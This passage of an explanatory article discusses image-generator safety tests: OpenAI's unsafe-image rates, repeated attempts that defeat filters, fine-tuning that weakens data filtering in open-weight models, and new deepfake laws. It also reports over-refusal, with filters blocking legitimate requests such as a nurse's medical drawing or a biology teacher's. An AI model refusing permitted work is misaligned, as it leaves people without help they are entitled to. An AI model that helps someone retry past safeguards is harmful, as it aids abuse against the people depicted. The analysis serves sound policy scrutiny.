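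In September OpenAI tested Images 2.5 in a similar way. With Sunburst, one of its two models, 77.0 per cent of the prompts led to a safe picture, the checks blocked 21.9 per cent, and 1.09 per cent led to an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. With Images 2.0, the last figure was 1.64 per cent on the same prompts, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The results for single categories rest on even fewer cases. For sexual content the rate fell from 2.07 to 0.52 per cent, but the percentages fit a test of 193 prompts, so the number of unsafe pictures fell from four to one. Sunburst showed no extremist pictures, but that test seems to have had only 39 prompts, and a true rate of 7 per cent could still give none. The low rate for sexual content also depends heavily on blocking. Only 10.4 per cent of the sexual prompts ended in a safe picture, compared with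 87.7 per cent of the hate prompts, and the checks stopped nearly all the other sexual prompts.

### What these tests leave out

Images 2.0 let through 0.87 per cent in April and 1.64 per cent in September. The rates differ because the tests used different prompts and methods. Each rate describes the model on one test, not how many unsafe pictures people get in ordinary use, where most ask for nothing forbidden, and OpenAI warns against reading it that way.

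The prompts were also fixed in advance, but people who want a forbidden picture adapt and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.09 per cent chance of success, someone who tried a hundred times would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. Providers therefore also have to watch for patterns across an account. OpenAI describes suspending some accounts for repeated biological misuse.

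The tests are also limited because they measure whether pictures break OpenAI's rules, not whether they cause harm. A generated receipt looks the same whether somebody wants it as a film prop or for a false claim. Sunburst's highest failure rate, 2.86 per cent, was in the category for violent and non-violent wrongdoing, which can include only requests whose purpose was somehow apparent.

### Refusing too much

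Neither of OpenAI's system cards reports how often the checks refuse a legitimate request. A filter that blocks more forbidden pictures usually blocks more permitted ones too. At 4 billion pictures a week, wrongly refusing one request in a thousand would block about 4 million pictures.

Satire is hard for safeguards to handle because a cartoon of a president in an absurd situation and a fake meant to deceive may start from nearly the same request. DALL-E 3 was built to decline requests that named a public figure, but in March 2025 OpenAI let its new generator depict adult public figures, who can ask to opt out. Medical pictures are also hard, because a nurse who needs a drawing for a leaflet on breast examination is asking for nudity, and the software can check the words and the picture but not who is asking. When asked about fake receipts in 2025, OpenAI told TechCrunch that people could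 use them to teach financial literacy.

OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to examine scientific infographics that Images 2.0 had made from test prompts. The expert thought a few were accurate enough to help a novice do harm, so the company now checks every request and result for such content. These checks will sometimes also block legitimate requests, such as those from a biology teacher.

Redirecting a request, as thinking mode does, is gentler than refusing it. A user with an innocent purpose still gets a picture, though it may not be the one they needed.

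### Why open-weight models lack these checks

The programs that check prompts and images are separate from the model and run on the provider's computers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model on their own machines and decide whether to use any checks. The developer can't see their requests, suspend their accounts or withdraw copies already downloaded.

Filtering the training data is the main safeguard that remains when a model's weights are released, since it affects what the model has learned. However, fine-tuning can weaken this safeguard by adding material that the developer left out.

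The largest known case of mass-produced sexualised images came from Grok, a closed service rather than an open-weight model. Its owner, xAI, could have checked every request and result, but that ability helps only if a company uses it. Vergnolle cites a report that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

### What the law now forbids

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal requirement.

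Platforms' duty to remove a picture begins only after somebody has published it. The law's definition covers nudity and sexual acts, so it would usually exclude the many Grok pictures that showed women in bikinis. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that the deadline is so short that platforms will delete pictures without checking the request, including lawful satire and news photographs.

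Sharing an intimate deepfake has been a crime in England and Wales since January 2024. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been a crime to create one of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, even if nobody shares it. The definition includes pictures in which only underwear covers the breasts or genitals. Ofcom can fine platforms that breach their duties under the Online Safety Act up to £18 million or 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. After Ofcom found that it could not investigate xAI, the government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

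The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban to the AI Act that took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies may not put on the market a system intended to make non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. They also may not offer a general system that lacks reasonable safeguards if such pictures are a foreseeable and repeatable result. The regulation's list of possible safeguards resembles OpenAI's layers: cleaned training data, refusals, filters on results and ways to report abuse. Safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably work. What a company must do after somebody gets around them depends partly on how it released the system, such as whether it was open source.

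For adults, the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people that show intimate parts or explicit sexual activity. It still allows cartoons, artistic nudes that aren't realistic, virtual clothes fitting and medical uses with consent. It also allows realistic pictures of partly undressed people whose intimate parts are covered, so it would not apply to many of the Grok pictures that caused the outcry, though those may break other laws.

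Fines for breaking the EU ban can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The European Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services, and is consulting on guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. NewsIreland.EU reported that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online on the afternoon the ban took effect, and that the only one that appeared to have gone was subject to Estonian law. One day is too short to judge enforcement. But sites run from outside the EU can ignore a fine more easily than a large platform can, so app stores, search engines and advertisers may matter more for enforcement than the sites themselves.
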